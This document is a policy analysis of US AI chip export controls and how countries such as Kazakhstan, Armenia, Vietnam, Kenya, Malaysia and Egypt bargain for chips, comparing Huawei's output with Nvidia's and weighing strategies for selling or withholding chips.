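Kazakhstan is in Group D and has needed licenses for advanced AI chips since 2023. When Central Asian leaders visited Washington in November 2025, Kazakhstan's digital ministry and the Kazakh-founded financial company Freedom Holding signed a memorandum with OpenAI and Nvidia for up to $2 billion in AI chips. The International Trade Administration's *C5+1 Commercial Deal Zone Announcements* (2025) lists the memorandum alongside a satellite internet deal with Starlink and a project to train Kazakh engineers in critical minerals.

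Kazakhstan already had some of the hardware. Its digital ministry had announced the arrival of a supercomputer with Nvidia H200 chips that May, according to The Astana Times' *Supercomputer With NVIDIA Chips Arrives in Kazakhstan*. The machine performs about two exaflops, or two billion billion operations per second. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so at Nvidia's advertised 8-bit speed the number of chips would be:

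2,000,000 trillion ÷ 3,958 trillion ≈ 505

If the ministry used 16-bit speed without sparsity, the number would be about 2,000. Either way, the supercomputer is small next to the later announcements, but the Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Turns from Pipelines to Processors* (2025) lists it as one of the three main parts of the $2 billion initiative, along with a planned 100-megawatt data center. So part of what Kazakhstan announced in Washington was already in the country six months earlier.

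Kazakhstan's plans grew again in June 2026, when the government signed agreements with Nvidia and Firebird, an American cloud company. They want to build a cluster of 100,000 chips in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz for $10 billion, according to Interfax (2026). The prime minister published an estimate of at least $3 billion a year in export revenue. That is $30,000 per chip, or about $3.40 for every hour of the year, so the estimate depends on few chips sitting idle and prices not falling much. No American license for the cluster or for the $2 billion purchase is publicly known.

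### Armenia: a license linked to a peace agreement

Firebird's first large project was in Armenia, which also needs chip licenses. In August 2025 Trump brokered a provisional peace agreement between Armenia and Azerbaijan. The Armenian Mirror-Spectator's *Nvidia Chip Transfer Approved, Major AI Project ‘Confidently’ Moving Forward* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan later said he had personally asked Trump to speed up the chip license and had presented it as part of that agreement. This is Pashinyan's account, and he had reason to show that peace had brought investment because he faced an election the next year.

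Firebird (2025) announced the first license for its project in Armenia on November 20, 2025, for an initial investment of $500 million. In February 2026, during Vice President JD Vance's visit to Yerevan, the company and the US government announced a $4 billion expansion to about 50,000 chips. A second license covers 41,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to bne IntelliNews' *US firm Firebird to expand AI supercomputing hub in Armenia* (2026). Three months earlier, G42 and Humain had each received approval for the equivalent of 35,000. Vance said the chips "simply do not exist in most countries in the world", according to Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject*.

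By early August, Firebird had opened a data center in the town of Hrazdan with 6,144 of Nvidia's B200 chips and 15 megawatts of power. That is about 12% of the 50,000 chips. None of the installed chips are GB300s, so the second license had yet to produce a known working installation. Nvidia's *Firebird Launches CIS Region’s Largest AI Factory in Armenia* says the company took just over six months to deliver the site. Firebird now plans to have more than 70,000 chips and 300 megawatts of power, twenty times the opening level, by the end of 2027.

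The Next Web's *Armenia just opened the region’s biggest AI factory* questions whether enough customers will send their work to the Caucasus. The first named customer is Perplexity, an American AI search company. Armenia itself could hardly use 300 megawatts of capacity, so the later phases depend on foreign customers, but Firebird can build in stages and stop if they do not come.

Armenia may have an advantage over Kazakhstan because an American company, Firebird, runs the chips, so officials in Washington can hold the operator directly responsible for following the license. Firebird also operates the Ekibastuz project in Kazakhstan, which should help that project's chances, but diversion is harder to prevent there because Kazakhstan borders both Russia and China.

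### Vietnam: a promise without a rule

Vietnam has spent 2026 trying to leave two columns of Group D, D:1 for national security and D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, though only D:1 matters for AI chips. The Communist Party leader, To Lam, met Trump at the White House on February 20. The Star's *Trump to remove Vietnam from restricted tech list, says Hanoi* (2026) reports that, according to Hanoi, Trump said he would tell the relevant agencies to remove Vietnam "soon" from the control list. During the visit, companies and officials signed memorandums worth $37.2 billion.

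The US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies in the region, said in *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap* (2026) that removing Vietnam from Group D would require technical reviews, agreement between departments and a new regulation. VietNamNet's *Vietnam urges US to remove export restrictions during high-level talks* (2026) reported that Vietnam's deputy prime minister was still asking for the removal in June. Vietnam was still in Group D in August, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's official list of country groups, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, and no removal had been reported by early December.

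Such changes can happen faster. The White House announced an agreement with Cambodia on October 26, 2025, and the State Department lifted its arms embargo on the country in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security took Cambodia out of group D:5 on February 3, 100 days after the White House announcement. Vietnam had waited 288 days by December 5.

Delays and uncertainty in licensing are a bigger problem for Vietnam than a ban. The business council goes too far when it says the restrictions keep Vietnam from getting leading AI chips. The Vietnamese technology company FPT says its data center has thousands of H100s and was ready to serve customers in January 2025. *FPT AI Factory Vietnam*, an entry in the TOP500 supercomputer ranking, lists a system with a theoretical peak of 67,443 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Nvidia rates an H100 at 67 trillion, which implies that the system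 has about 1,000 of them.

Leaving D:1 may also help Vietnam less than it would have in February, because the Commerce Secretary could now add it to the November rule's list of countries for which chip exports need a license.

Chinese suppliers are a bigger issue in Vietnam than in the other four countries. Washington has long considered keeping Chinese contractors out of Vietnam's digital infrastructure, including undersea cables, a key condition for help with advanced technology, according to The Star's *Huawei, ZTE seal 5G deals in Vietnam after US tariffs* (2025). Huawei and ZTE still won 5G contracts there, though ZTE's known contracts were worth only a little over $20 million. During To Lam's February visit, American officials warned his delegation that relying on untrusted network suppliers could jeopardize future American investment, according to a Reuters source cited in The Star's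 *Vietnam eyes new 5G deals with Chinese tech firms* (2026). By March, Vietnam was considering more 5G contracts with Chinese companies.

Vietnam has been more flexible on trade. In October 2025 it agreed to remove tariffs on almost all American goods while the United States kept a 20% tariff on Vietnamese ones (USTR's *The United States and Viet Nam Reach a Framework for an Agreement*). The full agreement was still unsigned on November 26, 2026. By then American trade officials had proposed a tariff of up to 35%, or 20% if Vietnam signs, and a Vietnamese deputy minister said his country had already made offers "at the highest possible level" (VietNamNet's *Vietnam offers unprecedented commitments in US trade talks* (2026)). Vietnam may have little left to offer on tariffs in return for export control relief, but it still has the 5G contracts to bargain with.

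### Kenya: no license needed, but no buyer

Microsoft and G42 announced plans for a $1 billion data center in Kenya in May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. It was to run on geothermal power from Olkaria and provide cloud services to government and business. By May 2026 the project was unlikely to go ahead, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

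Ruto blamed the project's stall on a lack of electricity. Tech Labari's *Kenya’s $1 Billion Data Center Project Stalls* quotes him as saying that one data center would need 1,000 megawatts in a country with 3,000, so Kenya would have to "shut off power for half the country". By his own figures, the share would be a third, and the first phase would have needed far less. Even if its entire $1 billion budget went to H100s at their release price, it would buy about 29,000. At 2,000 watts each, they would use about 59 megawatts, or 2% of Kenya's capacity. Ruto must have been describing a much later stage of the project.

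Money is a better explanation for the first phase. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*, Microsoft wanted Kenyan public bodies to guarantee to buy a set amount of computing capacity every year, but the government would not commit to as much as the company asked. This guarantee would shift the risk of an empty data center from the company to the taxpayer. Kenya's treasury also reportedly withheld approval for the government's share of supporting infrastructure.

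John Tanui, a senior official at Kenya's information ministry, says the project has "not failed or withdrawn" and that its scale needs more work, according to PC Gamer's *We would need to shut off power for half the country*. A smaller data center would need less power and a smaller guarantee. The American AI Exports Program could help finance one, but a loan would not bring in the customers the project lacks.

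### What each government gave and got

| Country | What the government gave or offered | Access it has now | Only announced | Terms on Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Lower trade barriers, planned purchases, a tax break for data centers | Imports without a license, with no promise that this will last | More trade in GPUs | Cooperation on export controls and investment reviews, without naming China |
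| Kazakhstan | Minerals and satellite deals in the same package | A small H200 cluster | $2 billion in chips; a cluster of 100,000 | None made public |
| Armenia | A peace agreement with Azerbaijan | Two licenses, one for 41,000 GB300s; 6,144 B200s running | More than 70,000 chips by the end of 2027 | None made public |
| Vietnam | Tariff cuts and $37.2 billion in memorandums | Case-by-case licenses | Removal from D:1 and D:3 | Pressure to exclude Chinese contractors |
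| Kenya | A site with geothermal power, but not the guarantee Microsoft wanted | Imports without a license | A $1 billion data center | None made public |

The items in the second column accompanied the chips but were not necessarily given in exchange for them. Armenia had its own reasons to want peace, and Kazakhstan would probably sell minerals to American buyers without getting chips in return. Armenia is the only one of these countries where a leader publicly linked a specific concession to a specific license.

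The size of an announced project is a poor predictor of access to chips. Kazakhstan's planned cluster is larger than Armenia's, but Armenia has the licenses. A license gives a buyer much more than a presidential promise, because a supplier can ship under it. Carnegie warned in 2025 that the State and Commerce departments lacked the staff to negotiate dozens of separate chip deals. Vietnam's long wait may be a result of that shortage, although Washington could also be withholding approval until Hanoi signs the trade agreement or drops its Chinese suppliers.

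Publicly known American demands about Chinese suppliers have been inconsistent. G42 removed its Huawei equipment before it got large numbers of chips, and Vietnam is under pressure over antennas unrelated to AI data centers. No similar demand is publicly known for Kazakhstan or Armenia. The Armenian licenses may contain an undisclosed one, since the US government rarely publishes license conditions, but an American operator would be unlikely to install Huawei equipment anyway. The condition would matter more in Kazakhstan, where the country's own government runs the H200 cluster.

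## What China offers, and how swing countries use the rivalry

Anyone can download leading Chinese AI models for free, and Chinese cloud companies sell services in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. Huawei and ZTE make plenty of 5G equipment, so Vietnam can buy it, but AI chips are much scarcer. By early December 2026, no foreign government was publicly known to have received Huawei's advanced AI chips. Even so, the possibility of a sale has led Washington to make counteroffers to Egypt and Malaysia.

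### How much computing power Huawei can make

Huawei's Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026. Most Nvidia chips are also far more powerful, so the gap in computing power is much wider.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
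| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chip compared below | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion |
| Memory speed, in terabytes per second | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |

Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 as a share of Nvidia's is then:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

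Epoch AI's most favorable estimate for Huawei is only 6%. It also expects the performance gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027, because Nvidia's next generation improves faster than Huawei's.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's for running models than for training them. Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, but the two chips move about the same amount of data per dollar, which often matters more for running a language model. A ministry that only wants to run a chatbot could therefore get reasonable value from Huawei if it can get 950DTs. Only about 320,000 of the 1.5 million chips are 950DTs, while half are the 950PR version, whose memory is less than half as fast. Nvidia's more mature software also gets more work out of each chip.

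Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies have only begun to make in quantity. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's own supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

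Other estimates also put Huawei far behind Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei will make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, but puts its computing power at only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Council uses this estimate to argue for keeping export controls, but its production assumptions are generous to Huawei. Huawei itself aimed to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's leading chips use two, so this would be enough for roughly 800,000 chips.

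### What China could supply if Washington refused

Huawei's ability to replace American chips depends on how many a country wants. In November 2025, G42 and Humain each received permission to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, or about 135,000 H100-equivalents. Matching one of those purchases would take 15% of Huawei's 2026 AI chip output. The 500,000 Blackwell chips a year that the UAE could reportedly import would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire output, even if they were all the slower B200.

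A government AI system is far smaller than the Gulf campuses or the commercial data centers of Johor. Malaysia has budgeted 2 billion ringgit, about $480 million, for a national AI project. If it spent the whole budget on Huawei's 950DT chips at Epoch AI's assumed price, it would get 24,000 chips, or 1.6% of Huawei's production for the year. China could probably supply several governments on this scale, but not the larger projects in the Gulf and Johor.

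Every chip China exports would also leave one fewer for Chinese developers, who are short of computing power. The research firm TrendForce expected China's market for high-end AI chips to grow by more than 60% in 2026, with domestic suppliers meeting about half of the demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Beijing might still give up a few thousand chips to establish Huawei in a new market, but it would be much less likely to give up a few hundred thousand.

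### The Malaysian announcement of May 2025

On May 19, 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend hardware by 2026. The Malaysian company Skyvast was behind the project, and DeepSeek would provide a model. It would have been the first national-scale system of its kind outside China. Less than a week earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned companies about using Ascend chips. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited the announcement as evidence that Chinese competition had arrived.

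The next day, Teo's office told Bloomberg that it was retracting her remarks about Huawei but did not explain why. Malaysia's trade ministry described the project as a private venture that the government had not developed or endorsed. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

The timing suggests that Malaysia wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington, but nobody has shown that American officials demanded the retraction. Teo may also have announced a company's hopes as if they were government policy. Either way, the episode is poor evidence that China could already export AI systems, although people on both sides of the American debate cited it as such.

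### Announced sales and completed ones

During 2025, Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand chips, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). The chips were its second-best model, because it could not make enough of the better 910C. By August 2026, Huawei had spent more than a year looking for foreign buyers without completing a deal.

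That month Huawei bid to build AI data centers for Egypt's government within 12 months. It offered 1,408 chips from the 950 series for training and 600 more, either the same chips or the older 910B, for two clusters that would run models. If all 2,008 were 950DTs, their peak computing power would equal that of about 300 B300s. Adeli (2026) points out in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* that the sale would have been the first known export of Huawei's most advanced chips. Proving that it could deliver would have mattered more to Huawei than the revenue.

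| When | Where | What was on offer | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia | 3,000 units of Ascend hardware | Retracted after a day |
| 2025 | Gulf and Southeast Asia | A couple of thousand chips | No completed deal |
| June 2026 | Latin America | Huawei was considering Ascend deployments | No known installation |
| August 2026 | Egypt | 2,008 chips | No known contract; Egypt announced a data center with Nvidia technology |
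| September 2026 | Malaysia | Ascend 910C chips for the national AI project | No known purchase; Malaysia now plans a Chinese and an American system |
| November 2026 | Customers outside China | Ascend 950 computing power as a cloud service | On sale, with no customers named |

The Latin American entry is the weakest because the head of Huawei's cloud business there told the South China Morning Post only that the company was considering deploying its Ascend AI chips in the region (Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

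Future chips could improve Huawei's chances, but they would not solve the shortage of memory. Its Ascend 960 is due to go on sale in 2027, and the company has been exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

### Chinese cloud companies abroad

Cloud services are easier for China to export. Alibaba has been expanding in Malaysia and the Philippines, and Tencent has been preparing its first group of data centers in Malaysia (Tanner, *Tencent Cloud gearing up to launch first cloud region in Malaysia*). Much of what these companies sell, such as storage, databases and website hosting, needs no advanced AI chips, so American chip rules barely affect it.

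AI services are more exposed. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. A bank in Kuala Lumpur that rents AI computing power from a Chinese cloud company may therefore be using American chips. Its service could depend on both governments, because Beijing has authority over the cloud company and Washington over the supply of chips. The November 2026 rule makes this arrangement harder to expand, because it limits supply to Chinese companies even when their customers are Malaysian.

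Huawei offers computing power that doesn't depend on Nvidia chips. On November 30, 2026, it began selling foreign customers access to clusters of its Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). It had announced the date in September, so the launch was not a response to the American rule that took effect 11 days earlier. Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes.

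The company has not said where the chips are. If they are in China, foreign customers can use them over a network without Huawei exporting any, just as Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips in Johor. This would avoid the delays of shipping and construction. But a government would have to send its citizens' records to China, and much of the purpose of a sovereign system is to keep control of those records.

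### Models that run on either country's chips

Models are the strongest part of the Chinese offer. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, so a user can download them, adapt them and run them on any suitable hardware, including Nvidia's. A country can therefore get its chips from one supplier and its models from another. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2025 that he wanted "the entire world to be running on an American artificial intelligence stack", as CSET records. Many users instead run Chinese models on American chips.

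The UAE has combined American and Chinese technology in one of its best-known AI projects. In September 2025, G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released a reasoning model called K2 Think. They ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras but built it on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, even though G42 had earlier broken with Huawei.

Other governments have made similar choices. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in January 2025 that India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers to address privacy concerns. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI program chose Qwen as the base for a new version of its model for Southeast Asian languages, after building earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. The program also serves speakers of Indonesian and Malay, so its choice affects the wider region.

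Broader data also show wide adoption of Chinese models. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Microsoft, which sells competing products, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek was two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions. Neither figure measures how much a country depends on Chinese models. A developer can download a model repeatedly without using it, or serve millions of people from a single download.

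In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, which gave other governments another reason to prefer models they can download. But downloading a model secures access only to that version, and a Chinese developer could keep its next model closed.

Chinese models need chips to run, so they do not replace American chips and may even increase demand for them. If an Indonesian company can download a good model for free, it can spend its budget on computing power, and Nvidia is the most likely seller. The US government may dislike the choice of model but still benefit from the sale of chips.

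### Finance and diplomacy

Chinese state banks have long helped foreign governments pay for Chinese technology. In 2019 Kenya arranged about $173 million in low-cost Chinese financing for Huawei to build a data center and smart-city project at Konza, a planned technology city. Such loans address the problem that later stalled the Microsoft project in Kenya, where the company wanted the government to guarantee purchases. A loan spreads out the government's cost, but taxpayers still have to repay it even if the data center has few users.

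*Caught in the AI crossfire*, by the consultant Guilherme Schneider in Modern Diplomacy, gives a hypothetical example of how such deals could work out in Latin America. A government accepts generous credit for cameras and policing software from a Chinese or Western supplier. Years later, it finds that challenging the supplier over errors or secrecy could put its financing and software updates at risk, which the price did not reflect.

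Chinese companies have made many technology deals in the Gulf, but mostly small ones. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports dozens of agreements with Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018, many of them for surveillance and smart cities. The largest contract with a public value was a $206 million joint venture in 2022 with SenseTime, a facial recognition company. Amazon's ordinary cloud region in Saudi Arabia will cost about 26 times as much. Many of the Chinese deals have no published terms, so their total value could be larger than it appears.

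Beijing also offers countries a role in setting rules for AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters there. China presented it as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries and help them build their own capabilities. This appeals to governments that saw the AI Diffusion Rule as a public ranking of their trustworthiness. But the proposal did not commit China to supply a particular number of chips, so it is a weak substitute for an export license.

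### Malaysia's two systems

Malaysia has taken hedging further than most. In September 2026 it was leaning toward Huawei's 910C for its national AI project, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Washington had singled out the 910C when it warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate American export rules. Stan (2026) notes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no government had yet openly defied that warning.

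Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said that Malaysia does not want to be just a consumer of foreign technology. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026) adds that a person familiar with the discussions said the government considered its choice of chips purely commercial. The two reasons are not very consistent with each other. Importing Huawei servers would also leave Malaysia a consumer of foreign technology, unless local companies built and ran services on them, as Anwar's government was encouraging them to do.

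In late October, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Anwar and asked for American companies to have a role in the project (Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026)). Malaysia had let the Chinese company Huawei help build its second 5G network after Ericsson won the contract, and Rubio argued that it could likewise make room for American companies in AI.

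By November 19, the United States had announced $50 million in support for Malaysia's national AI cloud, according to bangkokbiznews' *สหรัฐร่วมพัฒนา 'AI Cloud แห่งชาติ' มาเลเซีย* (2026). 何映辰 reports that Malaysian officials were unhappy about the request but planned to accept it and build two systems, one Chinese and one American. IBM would lead the American group, which includes Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. The American chip restrictions would not affect the group's system.

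Malaysia got a second bidder, some American money and a secure supply of chips for one government system. The money is about a tenth of the project's budget and would buy around 1,250 B300s. Malaysia's interest in Huawei did not protect its commercial data centers from the new license requirement, which took effect on the day the news appeared. Those data centers are worth far more to the economy than the government system.

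Two systems also cost more to run than one. Malaysia had designed the project as a single platform for all government data, including classified material. Officials now have to decide which data each system will hold and how the systems will work together. If tax records are on the American system and health records on the Chinese one, an application that needs both must move data between suppliers whose governments distrust each other. Keeping the systems strictly apart would be safer but would make each less useful.

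### Egypt's better offer

Egypt seems to have gained more from a Huawei bid. The State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival group from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before President Xi Jinping visited Cairo on September 1. During the visit, Xi and Egypt's president agreed to expand cooperation on AI. After Xi left, Egypt's technology minister met an American group of data center developers, and Egypt soon announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data center using Nvidia technology.

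The new project is much larger than Huawei's offer, even if the $1 billion does not cover all of it. That sum would buy about 25,000 B300s, which would use around 50 of the project's 200 megawatts. Like Huawei's offer, the project has only been announced.

Huawei's bid probably strengthened Egypt's position, since American officials began preparing their offer in direct response to it. It is harder to tell whether Egypt would have got an Nvidia data center anyway, perhaps later or on worse terms. Egypt has not publicly rejected Huawei's bid, so it can use the bid as leverage again while negotiating the details with the Americans.

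### Building at home and pooling with neighbors

Some governments want to depend less on both powers. Schneider writes that Brazil, Mexico, India and South Africa are investing in local data, language models and regulation to avoid what he calls technological vassalage. Brazil's 2024 national AI plan set aside 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over four years and included one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. India subsidizes the rent on tens of thousands of chips for its startups and universities.

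These programs give a country more control over who uses the chips, but not over where they come from. Brazil now needs an American license for advanced chips unless an exempt American company brings them in. National computing power protects a country better against a sudden cutoff than against a slow one.

A country can reduce this risk by buying chips before it needs them and by choosing software that runs on several kinds of chips. Both cost money, because chips lose value quickly and engineers have to adapt and test each model on Huawei's software as well as Nvidia's. A large country can spread that cost over many users, while a small one may be better off keeping a modest reserve of its own chips and renting the rest of its computing power.

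Countries could spread the cost further by pooling resources with their neighbors, which has so far worked better for models than for chips. A Chilean research center led the development of Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America built with data and expertise from institutions across the region. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, African governments and companies backed a proposed fund for AI, including computing power, but the $60 billion it sought had not yet been raised.

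Sharing a data center is harder because one country has to host it. The host gets the investment and controls the electricity, while the others still depend on a foreign government, though a friendlier one. American licenses also apply to particular sites and users, so one partner's ties to China could complicate access for all of them. Neighbors are often competitors too; Indonesia, for example, would like any Chinese tenants that leave Johor to move to Batam.

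### When hedging helps and when it costs

A Chinese alternative gives a country more bargaining power when the purchase is small enough for Huawei to supply and the government has not yet chosen a supplier. Egypt and Malaysia met both conditions. The UAE gained by giving up its alternative, since G42's break with Huawei helped make it possible to buy far more chips than Huawei could have sold it. A country can make that trade only once, and afterward its threat to return to China is less credible because it has so much American equipment to lose.

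The threat also works poorly for a country whose main interest is a large commercial data center industry. Malaysia could credibly threaten to buy Huawei chips for a government cloud, but not to equip Johor's data centers with them. Its best bargaining asset for those data centers is its usefulness to American companies, which have invested heavily in Malaysian data centers and chip packaging. Anwar seems to be trying to use it. In an interview quoted by The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026), he said foreign investors that want Malaysia's help protecting their supply chains will have to pay: "We are getting smart as a business." He also said Malaysia was not siding with either power, though he generally found Beijing easier to deal with.

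Buying Chinese chips is riskier than considering them. If Malaysia installs Huawei's 910C, Washington could treat the operator as violating American export rules and stop it from buying American technology. Keeping the Chinese and American systems under separate operators might limit the damage. There is no precedent for how Washington would treat a government that was a customer for both Huawei and American systems.

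Penalties can also hurt companies that had no part in a government's choice. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers including Dell and Super Micro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand (Tanner, *Nvidia’s manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA*). A Thai hospital waiting for a server, for example, would have had no control over Malaysia's dealings with Huawei or Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed.

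China can also punish a country economically, for example by withdrawing investment or favoring a competitor's exports, so Anwar has a reason not to endorse the whole American rule. On December 1 he accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on other investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His position may reassure Chinese companies, but it cannot exempt the Johor data centers that serve them from American licensing.

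## Selling or withholding: the trade-offs

In November 2026 the United States offered Malaysia $50 million toward its national AI system and began requiring licenses for most advanced chips going there. Both policies depend on guesses about what happens when American companies sell chips to countries like Malaysia and when they don't.

### Control, diffusion and leverage

In December 2024, Winter-Levy sorted American views on AI exports into three strategies. Control means keeping the most advanced chips, the largest data centers and the weights of the best models in the United States and a few close allies. Diffusion means getting American technology into foreign markets as fast as possible, with few restrictions. Leverage means trading access for concessions, one country at a time. Winter-Levy called these groupings "crude" and expected officials to mix them.

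Supporters of the three strategies disagree partly about how AI will develop. Control makes the most sense if breakthroughs come soon and suddenly, because even a short lead could then be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in a widely read 2024 memo. Supporters of control also worry that if three or four countries compete at the frontier instead of two, each will have less time for safety testing. Diffusion makes more sense if AI spreads through economies over decades, as electricity did, and the countries that use it most widely gain the most. Leverage can work in either case, but only if chips stay scarce enough that other governments will make concessions to get them.

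| Strategy | Main backers in 2024 | Main backers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | National security officials and analysts who expected rapid progress | Members of Congress from both parties, mostly toward China |
| Diffusion | Chipmakers, Meta and venture capital firms | Nvidia and the White House's science and technology officials |
| Leverage | The Biden administration and some advocates of AI security standards | The Trump administration, in its Gulf deals |

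In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios criticized the AI Diffusion Rule for putting partners like India in a "supposed second tier". The administration's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, wants to send American AI "across the full stack to partners and allies", according to Axios' *Trump's CTO pushes plan to take U.S. AI abroad* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

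President Trump's own dealings in the Gulf look more like leverage. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) calls his approach "transactional" and argues that he wanted to enrich himself and to strengthen American companies' hold on important markets.

Support for export controls is growing in Congress. The House's final version of the annual defense bill includes three export control bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. In 2025, the White House backed Nvidia's successful effort to remove a similar measure. Americans seem to favor restrictions too. In a survey reported in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*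 (2026), 64% wanted chip trade policy to prioritize denying China a military advantage in AI, while 24% preferred to let American companies sell abroad.

Few people in Washington object to swing countries themselves having advanced chips. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) urged the Senate Banking Committee to pass tighter controls on China and also to "export confidently to allies and trusted partners". The AI Overwatch Act would speed up such exports. Restrictions on swing countries are now largely a side effect of restrictions on China, so the case for them depends on how likely chips sold to a swing country are to end up helping China.

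### The case for selling

Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, warned that if the United States sold too little abroad, it would one day find that "Huawei is everywhere". For that to happen, China would need chips to spare, foreign buyers would have to want them, and early purchases would have to be hard to reverse.

China has few chips to spare. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that in 2026 Huawei will make chips with the combined computing power of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, while American companies will make the equivalent of 6.89 million. If a fifth of the American total, about 1.4 million, went to countries other than the United States and China, Huawei could replace only 4% to 12% of those exports, even if it exported everything it made. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if Huawei increased its production a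 hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China's factories, estimating that SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Huawei's Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced production lines for them. But Huawei is short of memory rather than dies. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030, so their weaker performance would become the main problem once the memory shortage eases.

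Foreign buyers have also shown little interest so far. Huawei approached the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, among others, about buying its older 910B chip but did not complete a sale, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to Export Ascend 910B AI Chips to Middle East*. Sacks used Malaysia's short-lived Huawei announcement to justify repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Fortune (2025), although no sale had taken place.

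Defenders of Sacks's argument can reply that the damage from refusing a sale may take years to appear. According to Winter-Levy, they believe that American controls on commercial satellites helped rival space industries grow. Buyers also don't need the best chips for every purpose. A government that only wants to run trained models might prefer a modest Chinese data center on its own soil to an American cloud service abroad. Sacks's argument is therefore reasonable for small purchases, and it would be stronger if Huawei solved its memory problem.

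Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without any comparable American controls. These examples show that China can build an industry without being pushed by American refusals to sell, but refusals could still matter, since a customer the US turns down could give Huawei money and experience it would otherwise lack.

Another argument for selling is that exports pay for American research. The best-known version concerns sales to China. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) describes a disagreement between Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei argued that even older American chips help China improve its models, and Krishnan replied that American exports take revenue from Huawei and slow its progress. Amodei's concern matters less for swing countries, unless their chips reach China.

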